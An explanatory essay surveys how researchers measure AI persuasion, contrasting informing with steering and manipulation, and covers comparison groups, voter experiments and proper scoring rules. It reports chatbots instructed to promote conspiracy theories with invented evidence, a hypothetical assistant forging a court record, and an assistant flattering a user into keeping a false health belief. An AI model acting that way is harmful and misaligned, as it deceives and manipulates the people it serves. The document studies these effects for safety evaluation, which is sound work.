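# Measuring whether an AI system informs its users or steers them

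## Why the size of a belief change does not show whether it was manipulation

People often form new beliefs after asking conversational AI systems about medicines, elections, investments or history. Researchers measure this influence by asking people how likely they think a claim is, letting them talk with a system, and then asking again. AI developers have begun running such experiments as part of safety testing, since a system that can change many minds could also mislead many people. But good answers change minds too, and researchers measure both effects on the same scale, so the size of a change does not show whether the system informed someone or misled them.

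Suppose two users each think a claim is 50% likely to be true. One asks an assistant whether her medicine interacts with grapefruit juice. It does, and the assistant describes the trials that found the interaction. The other asks a different assistant whether a local politician took a bribe. He did not, but the assistant cites a court record it made up. Both users now think their claim is 80% likely to be true.

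The figure each user gives is a credence, which is how likely a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1 or, as here, from 0 to 100. Raw influence is how much an AI system changes a person's credence, regardless of the change's direction, its accuracy or how the system caused it. Raw influence is 30 points in both conversations.

The first assistant was informing its user, which means changing a belief by giving evidence or reasons that bear on whether it is true. The second was steering, which means moving a belief toward a position for reasons other than its truth. Steering can happen without anyone intending it. If a company trains an assistant to win its users' approval, and the assistant drifts into confirming whatever they already suspect, those users become more confident in their suspicions for a reason unrelated to the facts.

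Manipulation influences people by bypassing or subverting their reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be hidden or intended. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), requires that it be deliberate and includes both exploiting biases and misrepresenting information. The paper contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. By this definition, offering a fabricated court record to convince someone is manipulation.

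The bribe and the grapefruit juice are invented, but experiments have produced similar pairs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. In the study that used the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. When the model argued for the theory, an automated fact-checker rated 22.8% of its claims false, compared with 4.5% when the model argued against. The fact-checker also rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Someone who saw only the sizes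 of the effects could not tell which group the model had misled.

Quiz questions leave less room than conspiracy theories for argument about what is true. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from late 2024, argued for the right option on some questions and the wrong one on others. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher when the model argued for right answers and 15.1 points lower when it argued for wrong ones.

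These pairs are easy to judge because in all of them honest evidence supports a true conclusion and bad evidence supports a false one. But a 30-point change could also come from an honest assistant that reports the best available studies and still leads its user to a conclusion that later work overturns, or from a dishonest one that invents a source for a claim that happens to be true.

### Performative power: raw influence as a formula

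Research on digital platforms supplies a precise version of the raw number. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to measure how far a firm that runs an algorithm, such as the recommender of a video site, can change the people who use it. To define the firm's performative power $P$, they take the average change $A(f)$ that each possible action $f$ would cause, and pick out the largest:

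$$A(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z(u), z_f(u))\big], \qquad P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} A(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the population, $n$ is the number of people in it, and $u$ is any one person. The data point $z(u)$ is whatever the investigator currently records about that person, for instance hours spent watching a certain kind of video. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions open to the firm, and $z_f(u)$ is what the investigator would record if the firm took action $f$. The function $d$ gives the distance between the two records, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average change across the population. For a finite list of actions, the supremum (sup) is the largest of these averages. Performative power is the largest average change the firm could cause by choosing from a stated set of actions.

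The investigator chooses the population, the actions and the distance, so the formula applies to an assistant unchanged. The population is its users, and the actions are the answers it could give to a question. $z(u)$ is a user's credence now, $z_f(u)$ is the credence that user would hold after answer $f$, and the distance is the absolute difference between them. Suppose that everyone who asks about the politician starts at 50%, and that the assistant has three possible answers. The forged court record would move users to 80%, an accurate account of the inquiry that cleared him would move them to 20%, and a refusal to discuss it would leave them at 50%. The average changes are 30, 30 and 0 points. Performative power is the largest of these, 30 points, and the forged record and the accurate account both produce it.

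This would happen in other examples too, because the formula does not include whether the claim is true. Choosing a different distance would not help, because every mathematical distance is symmetric, so a move from 20% to 80% scores the same as a move from 80% to 20%. Any measure built this way therefore gives the same score when a user moves toward a false belief and when the user moves back.

The 2022 formula for performative power has no term for benefit, and Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator need not even know what the firm is trying to achieve. Some later descriptions overlook this, including *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025), which presents performative power as an institution's ability to steer users in directions that benefit the institution. Hardt and colleagues do use the word "steering", but in a wider sense than the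 one given above. For them, a firm can predict people better by learning what they already do or by steering them toward behaviour that suits the firm, and a platform that did the latter with accurate information would still be steering. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) plots predictive systems on a grid with separate axes for the strength of a system's effect on its surroundings and the good or harm that results.

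### Why a regulator of markets can live with this

This neutrality is an advantage for competition policy. Economists traditionally measure a firm's market power by its market share or by how far it can raise prices above cost. Both measures are hard to apply to platforms, because the service is often free and people can open an account without committing to anything. Performative power can be measured without using prices or defining the market.

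Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a price-comparison site that depends on Google Search. In their example, Google supplies 80% of the site's visitors, and 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second. Online experiments suggest that consistent down-ranking could remove roughly half of those clicks. Multiplying the three figures shows that Google can influence about 30% of the site's traffic. A regulator can worry about one firm having that power at all without deciding which comparison site serves shoppers best. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) makes a similar point about AI and belief. It argues that systems that connect people to information and systems that target them with persuasive messages both give their designers power over those people, however the designers use it.

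A measure of power does not by itself establish harm. Hardt and colleagues write that "harm and power are two distinct normative concepts" and recommend their measure for flagging situations that deserve a closer look. They connect the two in one model, where people must spend effort changing themselves to satisfy an algorithm and the distance measures that effort. Every change in that model burdens the person, whereas a change of belief can leave someone better or worse off.

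The formula still has one use in studying manipulation. If the set of actions includes every manipulative answer the assistant could give, then no such answer can move users by more than $P$ on average. A low value would be reassuring, although a few people could still move a great deal. But a low value is hard to establish. Testing any single answer gives only a lower bound, since an untested answer might have a larger effect, so an evaluator who has tried fifty answers and found small effects has not shown that performative power is small. Even without manipulation, we would expect a high value from an assistant that knows a lot and explains it well.

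### Two errors in using the raw number as a safety score

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules by which it decides when a model needs extra protections. The threshold refers partly to the size of belief changes, covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors", but it also requires powerful manipulative capabilities and resulting harm. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the risk by those last two features and does not mention how far beliefs move. Akbulut and colleagues, also at the company, call their measure of belief and behaviour change "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word manipulative, because the changes may come from honest persuasion as well as from manipulation.

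A good tutor would fail an evaluation that used raw influence alone as the score and counted low numbers as safe, and could pass only by teaching less well. A student who starts a lesson 30% confident of a theorem and is 95% confident after following the proof has moved 65 points, more than twice as far as the man with the forged court record.

Correcting a deception can change belief more than the deception did. In a study by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory and raised participants' belief in it by 11.9 points. After the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and a second conversation corrected its false claims, belief fell by 15.4 points. One participant, unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose 50 points in the first conversation, from 49% to 99%, and fell 89 points after the second, to 10%.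 Flagging only the largest changes would not help either. In the researchers' first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, 16% of participants whom the model argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. A 40-point threshold would therefore have flagged debunking at more than twice the rate of arguments for a theory. This comparison is post hoc, and the ratio may not hold for convinced believers because all the participants began unsure.

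The score can also rank models in the wrong order. When the same researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. GPT-4o had raised belief by 11.9 points under similar instructions. A score based only on size would therefore rate GPT-5.2 as more dangerous, even though it resisted the instruction.

The opposite error is to pass an assistant that keeps people in a false belief. Suppose a man is 90% sure that a supplement will cure his illness. It will not, and a fair summary of the trials would lower his confidence to 20%. He asks an assistant, which tells him that he has clearly done his research, and he remains 90% sure. The assistant's raw influence is zero, which is the best possible score. Its performative power is above zero, because the fair summary would have lowered his confidence by 70 percentage points. But an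 honest assistant with the same range of possible answers and the same users has the same performative power, so this measure does not distinguish the two either.

Measuring the size of a belief change also misses failed attempts at manipulation. An assistant that lies to a user who sees through the lie has a raw influence of zero. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. They hold that process harm is always present, because the attempt does not respect the person's ability to decide, while outcome harm depends on the attempt working.

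Counting gains and losses in accuracy with opposite signs fixes part of this problem but creates another, because the two can cancel out. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, each question was equally likely to come with honest or deceptive persuasion. Average accuracy across both kinds was about one and a half points lower than that of people who worked alone. An evaluator who saw only this average would conclude that the model had very little effect.

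### What a better measure has to settle

The size of a belief change depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues used people who took the quiz alone as their baseline. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group information cards slanted toward one option, so their results show what a conversation adds to slanted reading. Costello and colleagues compared each person's belief before and after the conversation. None of these baselines would expose the assistant that flattered the man with the supplement. Doing so requires comparing his belief with what he would have believed after a good answer.

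Evaluators also need a way to decide what is accurate. A quiz comes with an answer key. The conspiracy study used another AI system with web access to rate claims, which is workable for claims about chemtrails but much less so for whether a minimum wage should rise. Where no accepted standard exists, an evaluator has to look for faults in how beliefs changed, or for signs that those beliefs depended on which of several equally accurate answers the user received.

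How much a user's own verdict on manipulation should count depends on when they give it and what they know by then. In the first conspiracy study, participants rated the arguments of the chatbot that promoted their theory as stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against it, and saw the two as about equally unbiased. They had not yet learned that the first chatbot had been free to invent its evidence. Approval would count for more from people who know how their belief came about and what the assistant left out. When the belief bears on a public decision, one might also ask whose approval matters, and whether the belief resembles what people conclude after debating the question with one another.

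An assistant can bring a user to the same true belief by explaining the evidence or by frightening him. Measuring the belief cannot show which method the assistant used, so someone has to read the conversation to find out. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore reports how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how far it changes what people believe and do.

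## Measuring the belief change: questions, comparison groups and follow-up

The amount an assistant changes people's beliefs is a poor measure of its safety, but most of the better measures still start with a record of what people believed before and after using it. Researchers usually get this record from a randomised experiment.

The evaluator first chooses claims on which few participants are likely to start at either end of the scale, so that their beliefs can move in both directions. For this reason, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) chose political issues with moderate public support for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Next, each participant records how likely they think the claim is to be true, and the evaluator randomly assigns them to use the assistant or do something else. Everyone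 then answers the same question again, and once more some weeks or months later to show whether any change has lasted.

If $A$ is the group that used the assistant and $C$ is the comparison group, the effect $E$ is the average change in the first minus the average change in the second:

$$E = (\text{after}_A - \text{before}_A) - (\text{after}_C - \text{before}_C)$$

Changes toward the assistant's position count as positive and changes away from it as negative. Averaging absolute changes, as the formula for performative power does, would count random drift between two answers as influence. Political studies often ask how far people agree with a policy or favour a candidate, rather than how likely they think a claim is. The change is calculated the same way, but such answers can't be checked against facts.

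### What each comparison group isolates

People who have no contact with an assistant may still change their answers, perhaps because the first question made them think. Subtracting their change from the change among the assistant's users leaves the total effect of the session. If the comparison group instead chats about an unrelated topic, the subtraction also removes the effects of talking to a chatbot at all, such as boredom or a better mood. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control. A participant might rate the claim that social media are making people stupid, but discuss whether dogs are better than cats.

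Having a comparison group read static text with the same content isolates the effect of the back-and-forth, in which an assistant can answer the user's particular objections. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41% larger effect. But the conversations averaged nine minutes and had room for many more arguments than the message, so some of the advantage may come from the number of arguments. A stricter test would give each reader a text containing every claim from someone else's conversation.

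Comparing people who use the assistant with people who search the web shows what the assistant adds to a source that people already use. Other baselines are possible, such as the slanted information cards that Google DeepMind's researchers used.

The choice can change the result completely. Suppose people start out 40% confident that a congestion charge would reduce traffic in their city, and are 52% confident after discussing it with an assistant. Three other groups also start at 40%:

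| Comparison group | Confidence afterwards | Its own change | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 40% | 0 points | 12 points |
| Static text with the same arguments | 45% | 5 points | 7 points |
| Web search | 51% | 11 points | 1 point |

The assistant's users moved 12 points in every row, but the measured effect depends on which source of belief the evaluator treats as normal. Compared with people who heard nothing about the charge, the effect is 12 points. Compared with people who read the written arguments, it is 7 points, which is what the conversation added to those arguments. Compared with people who used the search engine, it is 1 point. That small difference would be reassuring if the search results were fair, but if they were slanted, it would mean only that the assistant had moved people about as far as a slanted source.

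In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin, who worked on the 2025 experiments, argues that no baseline is correct in itself, but that if the goal is to learn what chatbots do to society, the right comparison is whatever people would otherwise have done. He criticises how people have read a study of flattering chatbots. Participants discussed real quarrels from their lives, and those who talked to a flattering AI were more convinced that they were in the right than those who talked to a non-flattering one. But in one experiment the researchers had instructed the non-flattering AI to regard the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. Many people would otherwise have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might also have taken their side.

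Tappin's standard is better for forecasting social effects than for detecting manipulation. He notes that political advertising is full of spin. A chatbot that misled voters as much as the advertisements it replaced would have no effect by his standard. Comparing its answers with honest ones would still show that it misled them, as with the flattered man and his supplement.

The choice of comparison also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques when they lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. As Tappin points out, neither the Act nor its guidelines specifies what "otherwise" refers to. It could mean no AI, a different version of the same AI, or another source of information.

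### Changing sides and changing confidence

A single average also hides the difference between people who change their minds and people who become more or less sure. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measure the two separately. They subtract 50 from each answer on a 0 to 100 scale, so that the sign shows which side the person is on. Let $x_i$ be the initial belief, $x_p$ the belief after reading the AI's response, and $a$ the AI's position, which is 1 if it supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A *belief switch* occurs when $x_i$ and $x_p$ have opposite signs. The *belief shift* is the distance moved toward the AI's position:

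$$\text{belief shift} = a \cdot (x_p - x_i)$$

If an AI disputes a claim and its user's confidence in the claim falls from 80% to 55%, the belief shift is 25 points, but there is no switch because the user is still above 50%. A user who goes from 51% to 49% has switched with a shift of only 2 points.

The researchers showed 304 Americans short AI responses to factual claims and to opinions. Low-detail responses had one citation and one key fact, while high-detail responses had at least two of each, plus statistics. They also varied the tone. Some responses hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", some expressed certainty with words such as "undoubtedly", and others did neither.

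More detail added 3.7 points to the belief shift and multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4. Compared with a hedging tone, a neutral tone added 5.8 points to the shift and roughly doubled the odds of a switch. A highly confident tone added 3.4 points to the shift but had no significant effect on switching, so an evaluator who counted only switches would have missed its effect.

Extra detail may inform users, since citations and statistics can bear on whether a claim is true. The effect of tone is harder to count as informing. A hedge is useful evidence when it reflects real doubt, but the researchers added hedges without otherwise changing the content of the responses, and every response to a factual claim was correct. The difference of nearly six points therefore came from wording that was unrelated to whether the claims were true.

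These differences between tones and levels of detail are more trustworthy than the overall size of the shifts. Wu and colleagues randomised the features of the responses but had no comparison group without an AI response, and participants could see their first answer marked on the slider when they gave the second. The averages also include the 19.3% of trials in which participants moved away from the AI's position. Some participants had misread that position, and the figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the position participants thought the AI had taken.

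### Answers that do not move at all

An average change of 12 points could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that three people in ten moved 40 and the rest did not move. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter by reanalysing an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. These beliefs were about the AI's reliability, not its claims, but the measurement problem is the same.

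The researchers compared the reports with Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a person starts with belief $p_0$ that the AI will be right, and holds it as firmly as if it rested on $S$ earlier observations. After $c$ correct answers and $f$ wrong ones, the belief should be

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

Across all reports, people moved about half as far as the rule requires, with a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match. This shortfall came mostly from the 67.3% of reports that had not changed at all since the previous one. Among those that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to what the rule requires.

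The second figure leaves out every case in which people failed to respond, so it does not prove that they are good at revising beliefs. Someone who doesn't move the slider may still have learned something. By the formula, a person who starts at 70%, with $S = 10$, and sees one correct answer should raise her belief to 72.7%. If she answers only in multiples of ten, she will report 70% again even though she has followed the rule exactly. Biswas and colleagues cannot separate this kind of rounding from real inertia. However, rounding is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the participants who never moved the slider had seen feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, and by the end of a task their estimates of the AI's accuracy were further off.

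Conversations meant to persuade show a similar split. Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after every message from the AI, and found that about half of their participants barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reversed the change. So an evaluator should report how many people changed their ratings as well as by how much. But an evaluator should not compare only the people who changed in each group, because the assistant affects who changes, and the groups would no longer be alike.

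### Voters, debaters and what was left months later

Experiments on voters are among the best-known examples of raw influence. In the American experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025), chatbots argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to an AFP article in *Vanguard*, a Nigerian newspaper. About one respondent in ten in those two countries changed their stated vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

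Most of the claims that Lin and colleagues checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones.

The 2025 UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues appeared in *Science* on the same day as the study by Lin and colleagues, and news reports often mix up the two studies' follow-up results. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AFP that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the United States and around half in Britain. The American figure comes from Lin and colleagues, and the British one from the UK experiments. The July 2025 version of the UK study gives a lower figure than Rand's, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month.

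Much of the same UK team later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the policy issues, researched them for about eight paid hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6. The AI's effect was therefore about 13 points compared with a neutral chat, but less than 5 compared with an elite debater. Its advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public and 5.9 over professional canvassers.

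Much of this advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

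In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, in a follow-up that they had not preregistered.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | What remained of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), UK | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
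| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero |

### How the measurement goes wrong

People who have just heard an argument can usually guess which answer would please the researcher. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A comparison group that has a neutral chat about something else gets no such hint, so it does not solve this problem. A human persuader is a better comparison here, because both groups hear an argument for the same side.

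Asking again months later also helps, because participants have less reason to please anyone by then. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that effects lasting this long are hard to explain as attempts to say what the researchers wanted to hear. That is a fair defence of the 1.9 points that lasted. The 11 points that disappeared may have been real changes that faded, or partly politeness.

Another check is whether people will give up money to act on a view. The same researchers let participants give away part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than people who had talked to professional canvassers. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either conversation.

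The middle of the scale is ambiguous, because someone who answers 50 may mean that the odds are even or that she has no idea. Wu and colleagues prevented participants from choosing 50, to make them take a side. But a person with no opinion then has to pick something like 49 or 51, and a trivial shift across the midpoint later on counts as a belief switch. Offering "don't know" as a separate answer would avoid both problems.

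Nearly all of these studies used paid volunteers from online platforms. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 94.1% reported at least moderate trust in AI, and 84.7% had a bachelor's degree or higher. Payment also gives people a reason to keep talking. The political conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people may be willing to argue with a chatbot about policy for that long without being paid. If one voter in fifty did so and moved 12 points, the average change across the electorate would be about a quarter of a point.

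Some participants also leave before the final question, which can distort the comparison if one group loses more people than another. Dropout rates differed between groups in two of the four 2026 experiments, but the AI's advantage remained under unfavourable assumptions about who had left.

Finally, most of these experiments instructed the AI to persuade, and the exact instruction matters. In the 2025 UK experiments, telling models to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. In daily life, people choose their own questions, and usually nobody has told the assistant which side to argue. Experiments that instruct the AI to persuade show how it can change beliefs when directed, but to measure its effect in ordinary use, an evaluator has to give a random half of the participants an unmodified assistant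 and let them ask it what they like.

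## Scoring users' beliefs before and after they consult the AI

These experiments measure how far an assistant moves people's beliefs. If the evaluator also knows which claims are true, they can use the same data to check whether the beliefs became more accurate. This requires a rule for turning a credence and an outcome into a score.

The simplest rule would penalize users by the distance between their stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, but this would give them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a woman is 70% sure of a claim. If she reports 70%, her penalty is 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so by her own estimate she can expect an average penalty of 0.42. If she reports 100% instead, she can expect only 0.30, because she sees a 70% chance of no penalty and a 30% chance of a penalty of 1.

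Under a proper scoring rule, a person does best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the credence $b$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\text{Brier score} = (b - y)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who is certain of a falsehood scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. To see why honesty pays, suppose a person believes a claim with probability $p$ but reports $r$. Her expected score is

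$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$
$$= (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Her report does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when $r = p$.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is $-\ln b$ if the claim is true and $-\ln(1-b)$ if it is false, so it depends on how much probability the person gave to the right answer.

The leftover term $p(1-p)$ is the penalty an honest person expects. It is largest at 50% and zero at certainty, so it also measures how uncertain she is. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) explains that every proper scoring rule has a matching measure of uncertainty. For the logarithmic score, it is Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory.

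### From movement to accuracy

Let $b_0$ be a user's credence before consulting the assistant and $b_1$ the credence afterwards. The improvement in the Brier score is the old penalty minus the new one. This is a difference of two squares, so it factors:

$$(b_0 - y)^2 - (b_1 - y)^2 = (b_1 - b_0)(2y - b_0 - b_1)$$

The first factor is the belief change, and the second determines whether that change helped. For a true claim, the second factor equals $2 - b_0 - b_1$, which is never negative, so becoming more confident in the claim helps. For a false claim, it equals $-(b_0 + b_1)$, which is never positive, so becoming more confident in the claim hurts.

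The grapefruit claim and the forged court record each moved a user's belief from 50% to 80%. For the grapefruit claim, which was true, the improvement is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For the bribery claim, which was false, it is 0.3 × (−1.3) = −0.39. The loss is larger than the gain because the squared penalty grows faster the further a belief is from the truth. An accurate account of the inquiry would have moved the second user from 50% to 20%, for a score of +0.21. Measured by performative power, that account and the forgery both scored 30 points.

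The assistant flattered the man who was 90% sure of his supplement and left his belief unchanged, so his improvement is zero. His final Brier score shows the problem, since it stayed at 0.81 when a fair summary would have lowered it to 0.04. An evaluator should therefore report the final scores as well as the improvement.

The formula also doesn't account for how the assistant changed the belief. An assistant that moves a user from 50% to 80% on a true claim scores 0.21 even if it invented its source.

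### A calibrated user who cannot tell true claims from false ones

Suppose a man reads ten claims about a new tax, seven of which are true, and is 40% sure of each. After talking to an assistant, he is 70% sure of each. His average Brier score before the conversation was

$$0.7 \times 0.6^2 + 0.3 \times 0.4^2 = 0.30$$

and afterwards it is

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

He is now less accurate about the three false claims, but the gains on the seven true ones outweigh this. To see what he learned, we can split the score into parts, using a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Group the claims by the credence the user gave them. Let $n_k$ be the number of claims in group $k$, $b_k$ the credence, $\bar{y}_k$ the share of that group that is true, and $\bar{y}$ the share of all $N$ claims that is true. Then

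$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (b_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

A person is calibrated if their credences match how often the claims are true, so about 70% of the claims they give 70% are true. Resolution is how well a person's credences separate true claims from false ones. Base uncertainty depends only on the choice of claims, so the assistant cannot affect it.

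| User's credences | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every claim (before) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 70% for every claim (after) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% for the true claims, 30% for the false ones | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The whole improvement came from calibration. The man is now perfectly calibrated, but he gives every claim the same credence, so he still can't tell the true ones from the false ones. The last row shows a different user with almost the same Brier score. She is badly underconfident, but anyone who knew her habits could use her answers to sort all ten claims correctly into true and false.

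The assistant may have informed the man by telling him that most claims of this kind are true, or it may speak well of every claim it is asked about. If only five of the ten claims had been true, the same change from 40% to 70% would have raised his average penalty from 0.26 to 0.29. When his credence in every claim rises by the same amount, his average penalty falls only if the share of true claims is above the midpoint of the two credences, here 55%. An evaluator who tests mostly true claims can therefore give a good score to an assistant that endorses everything.

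One safeguard is to include as many false claims as true ones. Another is to compare users with a hypothetical person who answers every question with the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this comparison when it scores AI forecasts. In the tax example, that person would answer 70% every time and score 0.21, the same as the man scored after his conversation.

### How bad is a confident error?

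The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for people who are nearly certain of something false:

| Credence in a false claim | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

If a claim is false, raising a user's credence in it from 90% to 99.9% increases the Brier penalty by less than a quarter but triples the logarithmic one. Each rule corresponds to an assumption about how people act on their beliefs. Suppose a person acts on a claim once her credence reaches a threshold $t$. She loses $t$ if she acts on a false claim and $1 - t$ if she fails to act on a true one. If we average her losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, we get half the Brier score. If we instead weight the loss at each threshold by $1/(t(1-t))$, which gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, we get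 the logarithmic score.

The Brier score suits a broad mix of decisions. The logarithmic score gives more weight to decisions where one mistake is far worse than the other, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together.

The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank assistants differently. Suppose 19 of 20 claims are true. One assistant leaves its users 99% sure of each claim, and another leaves its users 88% sure. The first group has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.049 against 0.052, but the second has the better logarithmic score, 0.227 against 0.240. Evaluators should choose a rule before they see the results, or require an improvement on both. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) counted a forecasting method as successful only if it beat simple baselines on both scores.

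The logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence is a practical problem, because people often claim certainty. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right 81% of the time. Those answers have an average Brier score of 0.19 but an infinite average logarithmic score. Evaluators can treat 100% as a slightly lower number, but the penalty for a confident error then depends on the number they choose. It is 4.61 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%.

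Both rules also count every claim equally unless the evaluator adds weights. A user whose score improves on the date of a battle and worsens by the same amount on the dose of a medicine ends with the same total score.

### Asking people who rarely think in probabilities

Most people rarely put a number on their beliefs. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, asked 300 novices how likely it was that a pictured white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that is a sign of cancer in excessive numbers. They gave participants brief instructions on judging probabilities and told them that half the cells would be blasts. They also said that greater certainty would improve a participant's chance of a bonus if the participant was right and sharply reduce it if the participant was wrong, but they didn't explain the Brier formula.

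The bonus was always $4, and the chance of winning it was 1 minus the participant's average Brier score in the final test. Varying the chance of winning rather than the size of the bonus is useful because people who dislike risk would otherwise have a reason to move their answers toward 50%.

Even so, almost half of participants' early answers were either at most 10% or at least 90%, although participants classified only about 70% of cells correctly. Payment gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it does not make their beliefs well calibrated. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper scoring rules did not improve people's calibration.

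Sun and colleagues used a format that may be easier. People first answered yes or no, then gave the probability that they were right. For nearly 35% of the answers, that probability was 50%.

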